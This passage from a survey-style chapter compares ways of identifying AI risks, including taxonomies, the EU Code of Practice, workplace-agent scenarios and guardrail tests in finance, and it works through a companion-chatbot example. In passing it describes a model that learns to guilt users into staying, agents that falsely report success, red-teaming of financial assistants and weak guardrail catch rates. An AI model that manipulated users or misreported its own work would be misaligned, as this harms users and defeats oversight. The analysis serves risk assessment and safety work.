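Agreement among simulated people is not much better as evidence. If a simulated parent, teacher and nurse all name the same risk, their agreement may only reflect one tendency of the underlying model. A real parent, teacher and nurse could also have read the same newspaper, but each would have their own experience with children, pupils or patients to compare it with.

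Zhou and colleagues warn against using their tool to avoid involving affected people, and say that companies must not give its output to auditors or regulators in place of real testimony. This seems right even if the simulations improve. A real mother can tell a company that it has misunderstood how its app affects her family, and can answer a regulator's questions about what happened, while a simulated mother can only produce plausible answers.

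Researchers could measure how far simulated people's answers differ from real people's. They could ask 20 parents of teenagers who use companion apps what worries them, ask 20 simulated parents the same question, and have people compare the answers without knowing their source. Zhou and colleagues call for such tests with the most vulnerable groups, whom a company may find hardest to recruit and may therefore be most tempted to simulate.

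## Risk taxonomies and their place in rules

A team that has no time for a workshop can go through a risk taxonomy instead and write down how each relevant category applies to its product. This can take as little as an afternoon.

### Where the entries come from

Compilers of risk taxonomies usually draw on published research, expert discussion, reported incidents and earlier lists. In 2021, Weidinger and other researchers at DeepMind published one of the first taxonomies for language models, using work from computer science, linguistics and the social sciences. It contained 21 risks in six areas: discrimination and toxicity, information hazards such as leaked personal data, misinformation, malicious use, harms from human–computer interaction, and economic and environmental harm. Many of the entries were forecasts, because ChatGPT did not exist yet. In their 2023 paper, Weidinger and colleagues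 treat such work as foresight, which incident databases complement. Li and colleagues instead built their taxonomy from 499 incidents.

IBM compiled its *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) for companies, drawing on research, real examples and experts. The list grew out of a white paper by IBM's AI Ethics Board. Each entry describes a risk, explains why it matters, gives a public example if there is one, and names related risks in other taxonomies.

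Compilers also have to choose how to sort the entries. Weidinger and colleagues sorted theirs mainly by the kind of harm, while IBM sorts by origin, which can be the input, inference (when the model is running), the output, or something outside the technology. Suppose a companion chatbot reveals a stranger's address. Sorting by harm puts this with other privacy problems, which is convenient for a lawyer. If the list is sorted by origin, the address in the training data and the address in the reply can be separate entries, which engineers may prefer because different teams look after the data and the replies.

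### The MIT AI Risk Repository

A team looking for a taxonomy now has dozens to choose from. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Risk Repository*, merged the risks from 74 documents into one database. In April 2024 they searched for documents on AI that mentioned a risk, harm or hazard together with a framework, taxonomy or review. With references and experts' suggestions added, they had 17,288 records. Software trained on their screening decisions predicted which records were likely to be relevant, and they stopped after screening 7,945, when it predicted that few useful ones remained. They read 91 documents in full and kept 43. By December 2025, experts had recommended another 122, of which 31 qualified.

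The researchers copied out each risk, as far as possible in the original words, and sorted the risks using best-fit framework synthesis. This method involves fitting the collected risks into an existing taxonomy, changing the categories where the risks do not fit, and trying again. They started from the taxonomy of Weidinger and colleagues, whose six areas are still recognisable in the first six of the repository's seven domains. The seventh covers failures and limitations of the AI system itself, including AI that pursues its own goals. A different starting taxonomy might have produced rather different domains.

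The database has 1,725 entries but far fewer distinct risks. For example, it lists "privacy risks" from one document and the leaking of sensitive information from another as separate entries. The researchers excluded entries that were too vague or did not describe a risk, and placed the remaining 1,506 in 24 subdomains, an average of about 63 each. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) reports that Version 4 added nine frameworks and about 200 risk categories in December 2025.

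The seven domains and their subdomains make up the Domain Taxonomy, which sorts risks by their effects. A second classification, the Causal Taxonomy, sorts them by three questions about their origin:

| Question | Answers, with their share of the coded entries |
|---|---|
| Who or what causes the risk? | An AI system (42%), people (38%), both together or unclear (21%) |
| Is it an expected result of pursuing a goal? | Yes (35%), no (35%), not specified (about 30%) |
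| When does it arise? | Before deployment (13%), after deployment (62%), both or not specified (25%) |

These percentages describe what people have written about, so they are no guide to how often each kind of harm happens.

The causal questions are hard to answer for the companion chatbot. Suppose users become dependent on it because it flatters them. If the maker expected this and wanted the extra hours of use, people caused the risk intentionally. If the model picked up flattery in training and nobody noticed, a coder would probably attribute the risk to the AI system and classify it as unintentional. The teenager's experience is the same either way, but a regulator might punish the first company and require better testing from the second. Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that many risks come from people and AI systems together and that their categories simplify this.

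### Going through the list for the companion chatbot

Slattery and colleagues suggest using the 24 subdomains as a checklist in design reviews. For the companion chatbot, a team might write something like this for 14 of them:

| Subdomain | How it could apply to the app |
|---|---|
| Exposure to toxic content | The companion stays in character and encourages a 14-year-old to skip meals |
| Unequal performance across groups | The crisis filter works in English but misses the same messages in Turkish |
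| Compromise of privacy | The app stores what a user writes about a classmate's illness |
| Security vulnerabilities | An intruder reads users' conversations |
| False or misleading information | The companion gives wrong advice about mixing medicines |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | A criminal uses the app's companions for romance fraud |
| Overreliance and unsafe use | Users stop seeing their friends |
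| Loss of human agency | A user lets the companion decide whether she should leave her husband |
| Competitive dynamics | Rival apps allow unlimited use, so the maker drops its daily time limit |
| Governance failure | Nobody outside the company checks the crisis filter |
| Environmental harm | Millions of long conversations a day use a lot of electricity |
| AI pursuing its own goals | A model that its developers reward for long sessions learns to make users feel guilty about leaving |
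| Lack of capability or robustness | The companion forgets that a user has mentioned a suicide attempt |
| Lack of transparency | After a death, the developers cannot explain the model's last replies |

The other ten subdomains need at least a short answer. The team could rule out "multi-agent risks" if the companion never interacts with other AI agents. It would have to reconsider if an update let the companion book restaurants. "Weapon development" mostly concerns the company that supplies the underlying model.

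The team should read the descriptions as well as the headings. "Overreliance and unsafe use" might bring to mind only a user who trusts bad medical advice, but the description also covers emotional dependence and weaker social ties, which are the main worry here. The team should also explain how each risk arises in the app, rather than just writing "yes". "Privacy: yes" is true of almost every app, whereas the sentence about the classmate identifies someone who never agreed to the app's terms and a piece of data that the maker could choose not to store.

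### The advantages of a fixed list

A checklist helps a team remember risks it might otherwise miss. Environmental harm, for example, appeared in none of the 119 stories about AI in the news. A team using the MIT taxonomy will come to a line called "environmental harm" even if no one had thought of it. The team may still decide that the app's electricity use is unimportant, but it will have considered it.

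The checklist is also quick to complete. At ten minutes per subdomain, it takes four hours, compared with at least 30 hours for the hazard analysis of storyboard tools. Reading all 1,725 entries at 30 seconds each would take more than 14 hours, so few teams will do it for every product.

IBM's free software, Risk Atlas Nexus, has a language model pick the risks that seem most relevant to a described use. This saves time, but people may never consider a relevant risk that the model leaves out. It would be safer to have the model rank all the risks and let people read as far down the list as they can.

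Taxonomies also provide a shared vocabulary. Slattery and colleagues give the example of "privacy", which can mean that a model does not leak its training data or that a government does not watch its citizens. A developer and a civil-liberties lawyer could agree that an app "protects privacy" and mean different things, but they would soon notice the difference if they used a taxonomy with numbered and defined subdomains.

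Risk Atlas Nexus also links entries across taxonomies, so a company that has sorted its risks by one list does not have to start again with another. Some linked entries describe different risks. IBM's entry for hallucination lists two related risks, "confabulation" from NIST, the US standards agency, and "overreliance" from OWASP, an organisation that works on software security. Confabulation is another word for hallucination, but overreliance is something users do. The case of the Colorado lawyer involved both hallucination and overreliance. A company that treated them as the same risk could fix one and record both as solved.

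Shared categories also let people combine information about many systems. A regulator who received assessments of 40 companion apps, all with the same 24 headings, could quickly count how many makers had considered emotional dependence. If the regulator received 40 sets of workshop notes instead, someone would first have to sort their contents into categories. The MIT AI Risk Initiative already applies its risk categories to reported incidents and governance documents as well as to predicted risks. CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) describes a joint project that mapped more than 1,000 governance documents to risks and other categories. Researchers could use such data to look for kinds of harm that have many reported incidents but few rules.

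Finally, a team can repeat the exercise after each update and compare the answers. Bagehorn and colleagues suggest that companies also document the risks they consider irrelevant. This can easily become a formality, but it gives an auditor something to check. If the maker of the companion app dismissed the risk of toxic content because it had "no users under 18", an auditor could test that claim.

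Comparisons between teams are less reliable. The model that makes users feel guilty about leaving could go under "AI pursuing its own goals", "overreliance" or "targeted manipulation", and Slattery and colleagues allow a risk to belong to several domains. This hardly matters to a team that only wants to find the risk, but a regulator who counted entries would get totals that depended on each team's choice. Slattery and colleagues have not yet tested whether outsiders would classify the same risks in the same way. They also did not have two people independently extract and code each document, so the database may contain some inconsistencies.

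### Three layers of evidence about one risk

Once a team has picked a risk from the list, it has to decide where to look for evidence. Weidinger and colleagues proposed three layers of evaluation in 2023, when most safety tests examined only the first:

- Capability: what the AI system and its components do, for example whether a model states falsehoods.
- Human interaction: what happens when people use the system, for example whether they believe the falsehoods and whether a label helps.
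- Systemic impact: what happens to institutions and society, for example whether people lose trust in the news they share.

Developers could test the first layer of overreliance on the companion chatbot in a day by sending the model "I have to go now" in 500 different wordings and counting the replies that discourage leaving. Researchers would have to follow users for months to test the second layer, asking them how often they see their friends. They might test the third by comparing schools where companion apps are common with schools where they are rare.

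The three results can differ. A model that never tries to keep users from leaving could still displace friendships because it is pleasant company, and one that does try could annoy users so much that they delete it. Weidinger and colleagues do not rank the layers or prescribe an order, and they point out that one layer can affect another. For example, the people who label training data bring their society's opinions to the work, and these can influence the model's behavior.

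### NIST's list of twelve risks

Governments also publish lists of risks. In July 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its Generative AI Profile, a voluntary guide. It covers 12 risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, and suggests actions to address them. NIST consulted a public working group and invited comments on a draft. It included only risks that already had empirical evidence, and left out speculative risks from more advanced systems.

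This choice works well for the companion chatbot, because the list includes emotional entanglement with an AI system, though under the unhelpful heading "human-AI configuration". But loss of control over an AI system has no entry of its own. A rule that requires evidence first tends to leave out harms that have not happened yet, even very serious ones.

### How the EU Code combines a list with a search

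The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice has a shorter list that includes loss of control. Independent experts drafted the Code to help companies comply with the AI Act, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The rules on identifying risks are in the chapter for the most advanced models, available in full as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Under Measure 2.1, every company that signs has to include four systemic risks:

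- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions

The same measure also requires the company to look for other risks. The company first lists possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It must consider incidents and near misses, information about similar models, and anything relevant from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. It then analyses each risk's nature and sources and decides which ones are systemic risks of its model.

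Measure 3.1 suggests ways to gather information for this, including literature reviews, incident databases, expert panels, and interviews or consultations with laypeople. These are only examples, so a company could rely on written sources and never speak to a user. However, Measure 3.2 requires some open-ended testing of the model to look for unexpected behaviour.

Under Measure 2.2, the company develops scenarios for each systemic risk it has identified. The Code leaves their number and level of detail to what is "appropriate" and does not specify who should write them. The company must then base its risk modelling on these scenarios. They can also affect whether a model gets independent external evaluation, which a company may skip for a risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. One of the conditions is that the company does not reasonably foresee any materially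 different scenario, so a company that thinks of fewer scenarios could find this condition easier to meet.

The companion chatbot shows how a company might drop a risk during the search. This chapter covers models rather than apps, so the duty falls on the company that supplies the model. It must consider "public mental health", one of the Code's examples, and might well include teenagers' dependence on companions in its first list. But a systemic risk under the Act must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale. The company could argue that teenagers also become attached to companions that run on older models, and take the risk off its list. The harmful manipulation category would cover a companion that steered millions of users towards a political party, but probably not one that was simply too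 agreeable.

The company also has a reason to keep its final list short, because for each systemic risk it identifies, it must write scenarios, evaluate the model, estimate probability and severity, and set criteria for what is acceptable. Naming four risks in the rules helps because a company must do this work for them even if its own search misses them. Whether it identifies other risks depends much more on its good faith and on what the AI Office is willing to challenge.

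A fixed list can also become outdated. The experts who led the drafting recommended regular reviews, perhaps every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases.

### Enforcement in late 2026

Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies must comply with the AI Act either way. According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they can show compliance by following the Code or by other means. The page lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list. That chapter applies to few of the signatories, since its drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies worldwide would have models advanced enough for it to apply.

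The AI Office has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, 2026). On 24 August it sent its first formal requests for information and asked companies whose models carry systemic risk additional questions about their duties (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The maker of a companion app has a separate, simpler obligation under the rule that chatbots must now tell users they are talking to an AI (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026).

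Martino Lena argues that access to documents is not enough, because companies still partly decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. Lena proposes another taxonomy, which would list these choices instead of risks, so that outsiders could see and compare them without the law prescribing how companies should choose.

Martino Lena also says that nobody compels companies to disclose these choices as decisions. That is a little too strong for companies that have signed the Code, since Measure 10.1 requires them to record the key decisions in their risk assessment and show them to the AI Office on request. The public cannot see these records, but the AI Office could already ask a company why teenagers' emotional dependence was on its first list of risks but not its last.

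## Case-based methods and taxonomies compared

Under the EU Code, companies start from four named risks and then search for others. The search adds less when existing lists already cover more of the relevant risks. In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) collected thousands of possible risks from AI agents in the workplace, tried to sort them into an existing taxonomy, and examined the ones that did not fit.

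### Sorting 8,589 workplace risks

The researchers began with O\*NET, a US government database that describes what people do in hundreds of jobs. They used 2,078 computer-based tasks from 209 jobs in 20 industries. For example, one task for acute care nurses was diagnosing conditions that could quickly get worse. For each task, they asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, for up to five ways an AI agent could cause harm.

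The prompt used Weidinger and colleagues' three layers (capability, human interaction and systemic impact). It divided the first layer into the agent, its goals and its environment, because harm can come from a badly chosen goal even when the agent works well. For example, a diagnostic agent whose goal is to get through many cases may put off the difficult ones.

The model wrote 8,356 scenarios, about four per task, and labelled each by severity and by whether the agent helps a worker (augmentation) or does the task alone (automation). The researchers added 222 workplace incidents from three public databases and the eleven main cases from *Agents of Chaos*, rewritten in the same format.

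They then tried to place all 8,589 items in the taxonomy that Li and colleagues had built from incidents. GPT-4o mini matched the generated scenarios to the closest category, and the researchers matched the real cases by hand. When several leftover items shared a theme, the researchers added a sub-category if the theme belonged under an existing category and a new category otherwise. The finished taxonomy has 15 categories and 44 sub-categories. One category, "erroneous actions", includes carrying out a task wrongly, so it covers the false police tip in Philadelphia, which fitted poorly into the earlier list.

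The generated scenarios seem reasonable, but only about 1% of them have been checked. Forty-five workers from ten of the jobs each rated ten scenarios about their own job, giving an average plausibility score of 4.03 out of 5. Workers in the same job rated the same ten scenarios, so the ratings covered only 100 in total.

Erroneous actions (2,558 scenarios) and capability erosion (1,782) together account for 52% of the generated scenarios. In capability erosion, workers lose skills or stop checking what the agent produces. The agent was helping a worker, not replacing one, in 97% of these scenarios. La Malfa and colleagues conclude that keeping a person involved does not make an agent safe.

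That is plausible, and research on older kinds of automation supports it, but the percentages describe only what one model wrote. The researchers warn against treating them as estimates of how often these problems occur. Some of the percentages also follow from the study's definitions. For example, 99% of the scenarios about lost jobs involve automation, which the study defines as the agent doing the task without a worker.

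### What ten earlier classifications left out

La Malfa and colleagues compared their categories with ten earlier classifications of AI risk and harm. Nine of the ten had a full match for discriminatory outcomes, and seven had one for physical risks. None had a full match for operational or strategic failures. Eight had nothing on operational failures, and seven had nothing on strategic ones. An example of an operational failure would be a quality-control agent that halts production by marking every item as defective.

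The gap exists partly because the classifications were made for different purposes. One of the ten covers only speech generators, and people who compile lists to protect the public have little reason to include a factory's lost output. The researchers also judged the matches themselves, using categories they had designed for workplaces, and did not check how many categories in the ten classifications are missing from their own. Still, a company that relied on one of these lists could easily overlook how an agent's failure would affect its business.

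### The test with 26 workers

To test whether people could use the new taxonomy, La Malfa and colleagues recruited 26 workers in software engineering, data science, design, healthcare and finance. Each worker classified five scenarios using three taxonomies: the new one, the one by Li and colleagues, and the MIT Domain Taxonomy. The taxonomies appeared in random order under neutral names, and the workers could answer "no good fit".

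On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating for ease of use was 5.75 for the new taxonomy and 5.46 for its predecessor. Workers rated the new one higher in 54 of the 130 comparisons, lower in 30 and the same in 46. The researchers report a 64% preference for the new taxonomy, which excludes the ties.

They tested their own taxonomy, partly on scenarios that they had generated with their own framework, and the advantage was still small (a standardised effect of 0.20). It may also be less certain than it looks. The main statistical test treated the 130 pairs of ratings as independent, although each worker supplied five. If each worker's five answers had been entirely repetitive, there would be only 26 independent observations, and the test statistic would fall from 2.23 to

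2.23 × √(26/130) ≈ 1.0

which is far from significant. The answers were probably not that repetitive, so the right figure is somewhere between the two.

With the MIT taxonomy, 52% of the classifications went into one broad category, "AI system safety, failures, and limitations". La Malfa and colleagues therefore left that taxonomy out of the paired comparison, arguing that it only looked easy to use. The choice of scenarios must partly explain this concentration, since they all concerned AI agents at work, while the MIT taxonomy also has to cover risks as different as deepfakes and pollution. But a label that applies to half of a company's risks does not help the company decide who should deal with them. A family doctor in the study preferred the new taxonomy because it named the danger to patients from a wrong prescription, while the MIT taxonomy emphasised the technical failure.

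### How the starting material limits the results

The new taxonomy has a category for geopolitical and security risks, which the researchers formed entirely from cases among the 222 incidents. None of the 8,356 generated scenarios belongs in it.

GPT-4o mini probably produced no scenarios about conflict between states because each prompt described one task in one job, such as a manager checking a report. Other large-scale risks were also rare, with only 34 scenarios about the functioning of society and 30 about the environment. La Malfa and colleagues attribute the low number for society to their task-by-task method, since most of the earlier classifications cover that risk well.

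Incident databases have the opposite weakness, because they rarely capture slow harms such as capability erosion. Invented facts, however, are more common in incidents than in scenarios. Fabrication appears in 57 of the 8,356 generated scenarios (0.7%), whereas Li and colleagues found hallucination in 56 of 499 incidents (11%). The two studies define the problem somewhat differently, but a lawyer who cites nonexistent cases is also much more likely to make the news than a nurse who loses a skill.

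Earlier taxonomies can contain risks that neither source would supply. La Malfa and colleagues count 48 sub-categories in the taxonomy by Li and colleagues, but only 41 harms appeared in the incidents. The coders seem to have taken the other seven from earlier taxonomies. A team that worked only from those incidents would have missed them.

### General safety categories in finance

A general taxonomy can also fail because the risks in one industry depend on that industry's rules. In *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services*, Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied this at Bloomberg, which sells data and software to financial firms. They drew up 12 content categories, plus two for rules specific to a country or product. Some are familiar, such as offensive language and personal information. Others come from financial regulation, such as sharing information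 that could lead to insider trading, or giving investment advice when the firm should stay impartial.

They then tested four guardrails, which are programs that flag unsafe inputs to, or outputs from, a generative AI system. The test data came from four events in which people with backgrounds in finance, security and AI engineering tried to make financial question-answering systems misbehave. At least three trained annotators labelled most of the messages, and two subject experts labelled the other 2,337 without detailed instructions. The data contained 10,400 inputs, 5,898 of them unsafe, and 7,340 outputs, 772 of them unsafe. Finance experts also wrote 649 ordinary business questions that a guardrail should let through.

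The researchers ran each guardrail twice, first with its own safety categories and then with financial categories added to its instructions:

| Guardrail | Unsafe inputs caught, own categories | Unsafe inputs caught, categories added | Ordinary questions flagged, categories added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 7% | 2% | 0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 22% | 23% | 5.2% |
| AEGIS | 17% | 22% | 0.8% |
| ShieldGemma | 10% | 35% | 32.8% |

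The guardrails caught at most 12% of the unsafe outputs when they used their own categories. Nearly every version let through "Should I buy SPY today?", a question about a fund that tracks the US stock market. There is no general safety reason to block that question, but a firm without permission to give investment advice could get into trouble by answering it.

The version of ShieldGemma with added categories caught the most, but it would be unusable. Suppose a bank's assistant receives 10,000 questions a day and ten of them are unsafe. At the rates in the table, the guardrail would catch three or four of the ten and block nearly 3,300 harmless questions.

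The guardrails also struggled with risks that their developers had meant them to recognise. Llama Guard 3 had an F1 score of 0.94 on its developers' own test, but only 0.34 on violence, weapons, self-harm and similar subjects in the Bloomberg data. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of unsafe messages caught with the share of alarms that are correct.

Gehrmann and colleagues conclude that general taxonomies and guardrails leave a "safety gap" in specialised fields. The results support this for the four guardrails tested, but they do not show that a better list of categories would close the gap. Adding the missing categories hardly helped Llama Guard 3, and the researchers suspect the models had learned their original categories too firmly to adopt others from a prompt. The researchers did not train a guardrail on their new taxonomy. The four guardrails are also old, and a current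 model might follow the same written rules much better.

Their standard of safety is also that of a company. The question "Should I quit my job?" counts as unsafe because it is unrelated to finance, so some of the failures would not hurt anyone.

The starting material affected this study as well. The testers had learned the taxonomy beforehand, so they mostly looked for what was on it. They were also reluctant to write discriminatory messages, which left only ten examples of discrimination among the inputs. Because the taxonomy covers only what is visible in a message, it leaves out the risk that many firms rely on the same model and all make the same bad investment.

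### Risks found by each method

The table below gives an example of what each method has found for seven kinds of risk. A dash means the method's main studies gave no clear example.

| Risk | Incidents | Observed systems | Hazard analysis | Scenarios | Workshops | Taxonomies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors and failures | Invented court cases | Agents that falsely report success | Misunderstood sepsis alarms | Unchecked AI news articles | Unsafe or unreliable systems (6 of 14 lay groups) | Lack of capability or robustness |
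| Misuse | Deepfake fraud | An impostor who takes control of an agent | Videos that spread false information | Disinformation | Scams in many languages | Fraud, cyberattacks, weapons |
| Privacy and security | Scraping of personal data | A Social Security number in a forwarded email | Sexual images of people who never consented | Hacking | Loss of privacy (4 of 14 lay groups) | Privacy, security vulnerabilities |
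| Slow effects on users | Hardly any | – | Loss of creativity | Addiction | Heavy reliance on AI answers | Overreliance, loss of agency |
| Work and inequality | AI images in place of an illustrator's | – | Loss of accessibility | Unemployment | Tools that people cannot afford | Economic harm |
| Environment | Resource demands (3 of 499 incidents) | – | – | None in 119 stories about news | Harm to the environment (2 of 14 lay groups) | Environmental harm |
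| Organisations and competition | Late discovery of a false police tip | Models possibly past a company's warning threshold | Safety requirements that arrive too late | Editors who save money on checking | Races between AI developers | Competitive dynamics, governance failure |

Only the workshop and taxonomy columns have an example in every row. The workshop examples come from several workshops, whose participants included lay groups, trust-and-safety experts and players of a strategy game. People who compile taxonomies take entries from all the other columns, so the full taxonomy column does not show that taxonomies are the best way to find risks. But a taxonomy does keep a record of risks that people tend to forget, such as harm to the environment, where most of the other methods found little or nothing.

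Readers cannot use the table to rank the methods, because the studies covered different products and had different aims. Researchers who watch six agents for two weeks cannot observe a user slowly losing a skill. A storyboard artist interviewed about making videos is unlikely to mention electricity use.

### Novelty and context

A risk can be new to people working on AI risk but familiar to specialists in other fields. Factory managers already worry about operational failure, and bank compliance officers know about insider trading, but the general AI risk lists hardly covered either. Case-based methods seem most useful for bringing this specialist knowledge into AI risk work, and they have found few harms that nobody had imagined.

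The ratings of the workplace scenarios fit this view. Workers gave them an average of 2.96 out of 5 for originality, while Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model that rated the whole collection, gave 1.80. La Malfa and colleagues suggest that the model recognised patterns from its training data. If so, a risk can be familiar to someone who has read a great deal about AI but fairly new to an accountant about to work with an agent, and the accountant's view matters more for preventing harm.

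Case-based methods have a clearer advantage in describing context. Govers and colleagues asked their workshop teams to describe each risk specifically enough for another developer to act on it. For a companion chatbot, "mental health" was too vague, but a relationship in which the companion flatters the user was specific enough, because a developer could make the companion disagree more often.

Some risks can be recognised only in context. Gehrmann and colleagues give the example of an assistant that tells a user that a certain company "is great at that". The answer seems harmless unless one knows that the user had asked which accounting firm would help to avoid audits. Investment advice is ordinary business for a fund manager, but a software vendor that gives it by accident may become subject to financial regulation. A single taxonomy entry for "financial advice" therefore cannot provide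 suitable guidance for both firms.

Experts can also see differences within a category that looks uniform to outsiders. One specialist Fröhling and colleagues interviewed about the AI toy pointed out that three-year-olds and twelve-year-olds are completely different audiences. The same specialist wondered whether some cultures would object if the toy made girls enthusiastic about science. A product team with only the heading "child safety" would probably have missed both points.

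### Cost, repeatability and aggregation

A checklist takes hours and a hazard analysis takes days, because other people have already done most of the work for the checklist. Workshops require less of participants' time, and less money to pay for it, than their reputation suggests. Govers and colleagues ran ten evaluation workshops in which 54 people, each paid £20 for a 105-minute session, named 264 risks. That is about £4 and 21 minutes of participant time per risk, and the teams also produced benefits and mitigations. These figures exclude the cost of recruiting people, running the sessions and rating the results.

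Generated scenarios cost very little to produce, but people still have to read them. At 30 seconds each, the 8,356 workplace scenarios would take almost 70 hours. The best use of such a collection may be for workers to read the scenarios about their own job, which number about 40 on average and would take about 20 minutes.

Repeatability is harder to compare because it applies both to the search for risks and to the judgement of what the search produced. Two teams with the same checklist will see the same headings, even if they write different answers under them, while two workshops may discuss entirely different subjects. The five raters in the workshop study agreed fairly well in their judgements, with an average of 0.71 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). This shows only that people score a given list similarly, and does not show that another group would have written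 the same list.

Even high agreement between raters can mean little when nearly all the ratings are the same. La Malfa and colleagues had a second model rate 370 of their scenarios, and it put 98.9% in the same plausibility band (positive, neutral or negative) as the first model had. But the first model rated nearly every scenario plausible. If each model independently rated 99% of scenarios plausible and the other 1% neutral, they would agree by chance about 98% of the time (0.99² + 0.01² ≈ 0.98). The 98.9% figure is therefore almost no evidence of whether the models could tell plausible scenarios from implausible ones.

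Taxonomies are clearly better for combining results from many products or groups. Zhou and colleagues needed one to make sense of the ideas from their 11 Futures Wheel teams. Sorting those ideas into the MIT domains showed that teams with the network's list had named an average of 3.5 failures of the AI system itself, while teams with the practitioners' list had named none.

Software can now do much of the sorting. Fröhling and colleagues had OpenAI's o3 assign each risk to one of six areas, such as social, legal or political. On a sample of 25 risks, its labels came close to those a researcher had assigned independently (F1 = 0.86). The sample is small, but a model that makes occasional mistakes is good enough for a rough count.

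However, a reader who sees only the combined totals cannot tell which entries describe something that happened. In the workplace study, an *Agents of Chaos* case based on days of logs became one entry among 8,589, in the same format as a fictional paragraph generated by GPT-4o mini. Anyone who combines sources in this way should at least mark each entry as observed, reported or imagined, and count the three separately.

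### Using cases and lists together

Case-based methods and taxonomies have informed each other for years. For example, when Li and colleagues revised earlier taxonomies to fit their incidents, they made privacy its own category because the two main lists they started from treated it as a single harm. La Malfa and colleagues then used new cases to revise that taxonomy. Scenarios can also inform taxonomies. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) explores what could go wrong when AI systems affect one another, including in smart electricity grids and social welfare, and builds a taxonomy from the resulting patterns.

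Taxonomies also help people find cases. The workshop tool that Govers and colleagues built used its taxonomy to suggest risks in areas a team had not yet covered. Gehrmann and colleagues trained their testers on a taxonomy, and they recommend turning such testers' findings into a fixed set of tests for later versions of a product. People who label the test data may then find that a definition is too vague. This happened in Gehrmann and colleagues' project, and the researchers refined their guidelines as they went.

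For a team with a single product, the order of the methods probably matters. If the team reads a taxonomy first, it may look only for the risks listed there, like the testers in finance. It would be better to hold the workshop or write the scenarios first, then use a taxonomy to find risks the team missed, and then return to concrete cases to work out how each new risk could arise in the product.

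The team should also record whatever does not fit the taxonomy. In the companion chatbot's Futures Wheel, one consequence was that fewer pupils would warn a teacher about a friend in danger. Filed under the closest MIT subdomain, "overreliance and unsafe use", this looks like a problem for the person who uses the app too much, and the fact that a friend used to be a safeguard is lost. If other teams report similar gaps, the taxonomy's maintainers have a reason to add an entry for safeguards that weaken when people talk to each other less. Until then, the team can file the risk under overreliance and attach the original note, so that the people who work on the crisis filter know why the filter now matters more.

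## Checking whether the risks found are real and complete

The number of risks a method produces is weak evidence that the method is good, because a team can double the length of its list without learning anything. It can write down every risk of the companion chatbot once for teenagers and once for adults, or add vague entries such as "loss of trust". Experts' ratings of plausibility are not much better evidence, since experts favour familiar risks. A team can instead estimate how many risks are still missing, test whether different people would sort and count the risks the same way, and compare old warnings with what happened later.

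### When new sessions stop adding risks

Researchers who run interviews or workshops often stop when new sessions no longer add anything, a point they call saturation. According to *A simple method to assess and report thematic saturation in qualitative research*, Glaser and Strauss introduced the idea in 1967 for researchers who build theories from interviews and similar material. Others now use it more loosely. *Saturation in qualitative research* (Saunders, Sim and colleagues, 2017) identifies four distinct approaches to saturation, so a team that claims it should explain what they mean by the term. For example, sessions usually stop producing new categories of risk before they stop producing new risks. A tenth workshop on the chatbot may produce no categories beyond "privacy" and "overreliance" but still reveal a new way for the app to expose a secret.

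Suppose a team stops after three sessions in a row without a new risk. A risk that comes up in one session out of ten has a 73% chance of not coming up in any of the three (0.9³). Even if five such risks remain undiscovered and come up independently, there is a 21% chance that none of them appears (0.9¹⁵).

Saturation also depends on whom the team asks. Van Rijnsoever (2017), in *(I Can't Get No) Saturation*, simulated populations whose groups held different information. Choosing each new source for what it could add was much more efficient than choosing at random. A team that has already run six workshops with developers would probably learn more from school nurses than from a seventh group of developers.

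Repeated runs of the simulated Futures Wheel also reached saturation, but people then named risks that the runs had missed. Every run used the same model, so repeating them was like questioning one participant repeatedly.

### Estimating how many risks are missing

Biologists use a method called capture–recapture to estimate the size of an animal population. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and then catch a second group. If many of the second group have marks, the population is probably small. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) describes how software engineers use the method to estimate how many defects remain undiscovered. A defect that two inspectors find separately counts as recaptured.

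Suppose that team A finds 30 risks of the companion chatbot and team B, working separately, finds 24. Twelve are on both lists. Team A therefore found half of team B's risks. If it also found half of all the risks, the total is 60:

N = 30 × 24 / 12 = 60

Together the teams have found 30 + 24 − 12 = 42 different risks, so about 18 remain unseen.

This assumes that every risk is equally easy to find and that the teams find risks independently. If both teams have the same blind spots, the estimate will be too low. Suppose the app has 100 risks, but 40 of them are noticeable only to people who live or work with teenagers, and both teams consist of developers. Team A finds half of the other 60 risks and team B finds 40% of them. On average, they will have 12 in common, as before. The estimate is still 60, but 58 risks remain unseen rather than the 18 it implies.

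Briand and colleagues tested several versions of the method on data from NASA, where software professionals had inspected requirements documents with a known number of defects. The estimates were usually too low, and no version was accurate enough with fewer than four inspectors. With four or five, the better versions had a median error of 5% to 16%. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also warn of underestimates, because software inspections do not fully meet the method's assumptions.

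For four inspectors, Briand and colleagues recommend a "jackknife" estimator, which allows some defects to be harder to find than others. Its simplest form is

N = S + f × (k − 1) / k

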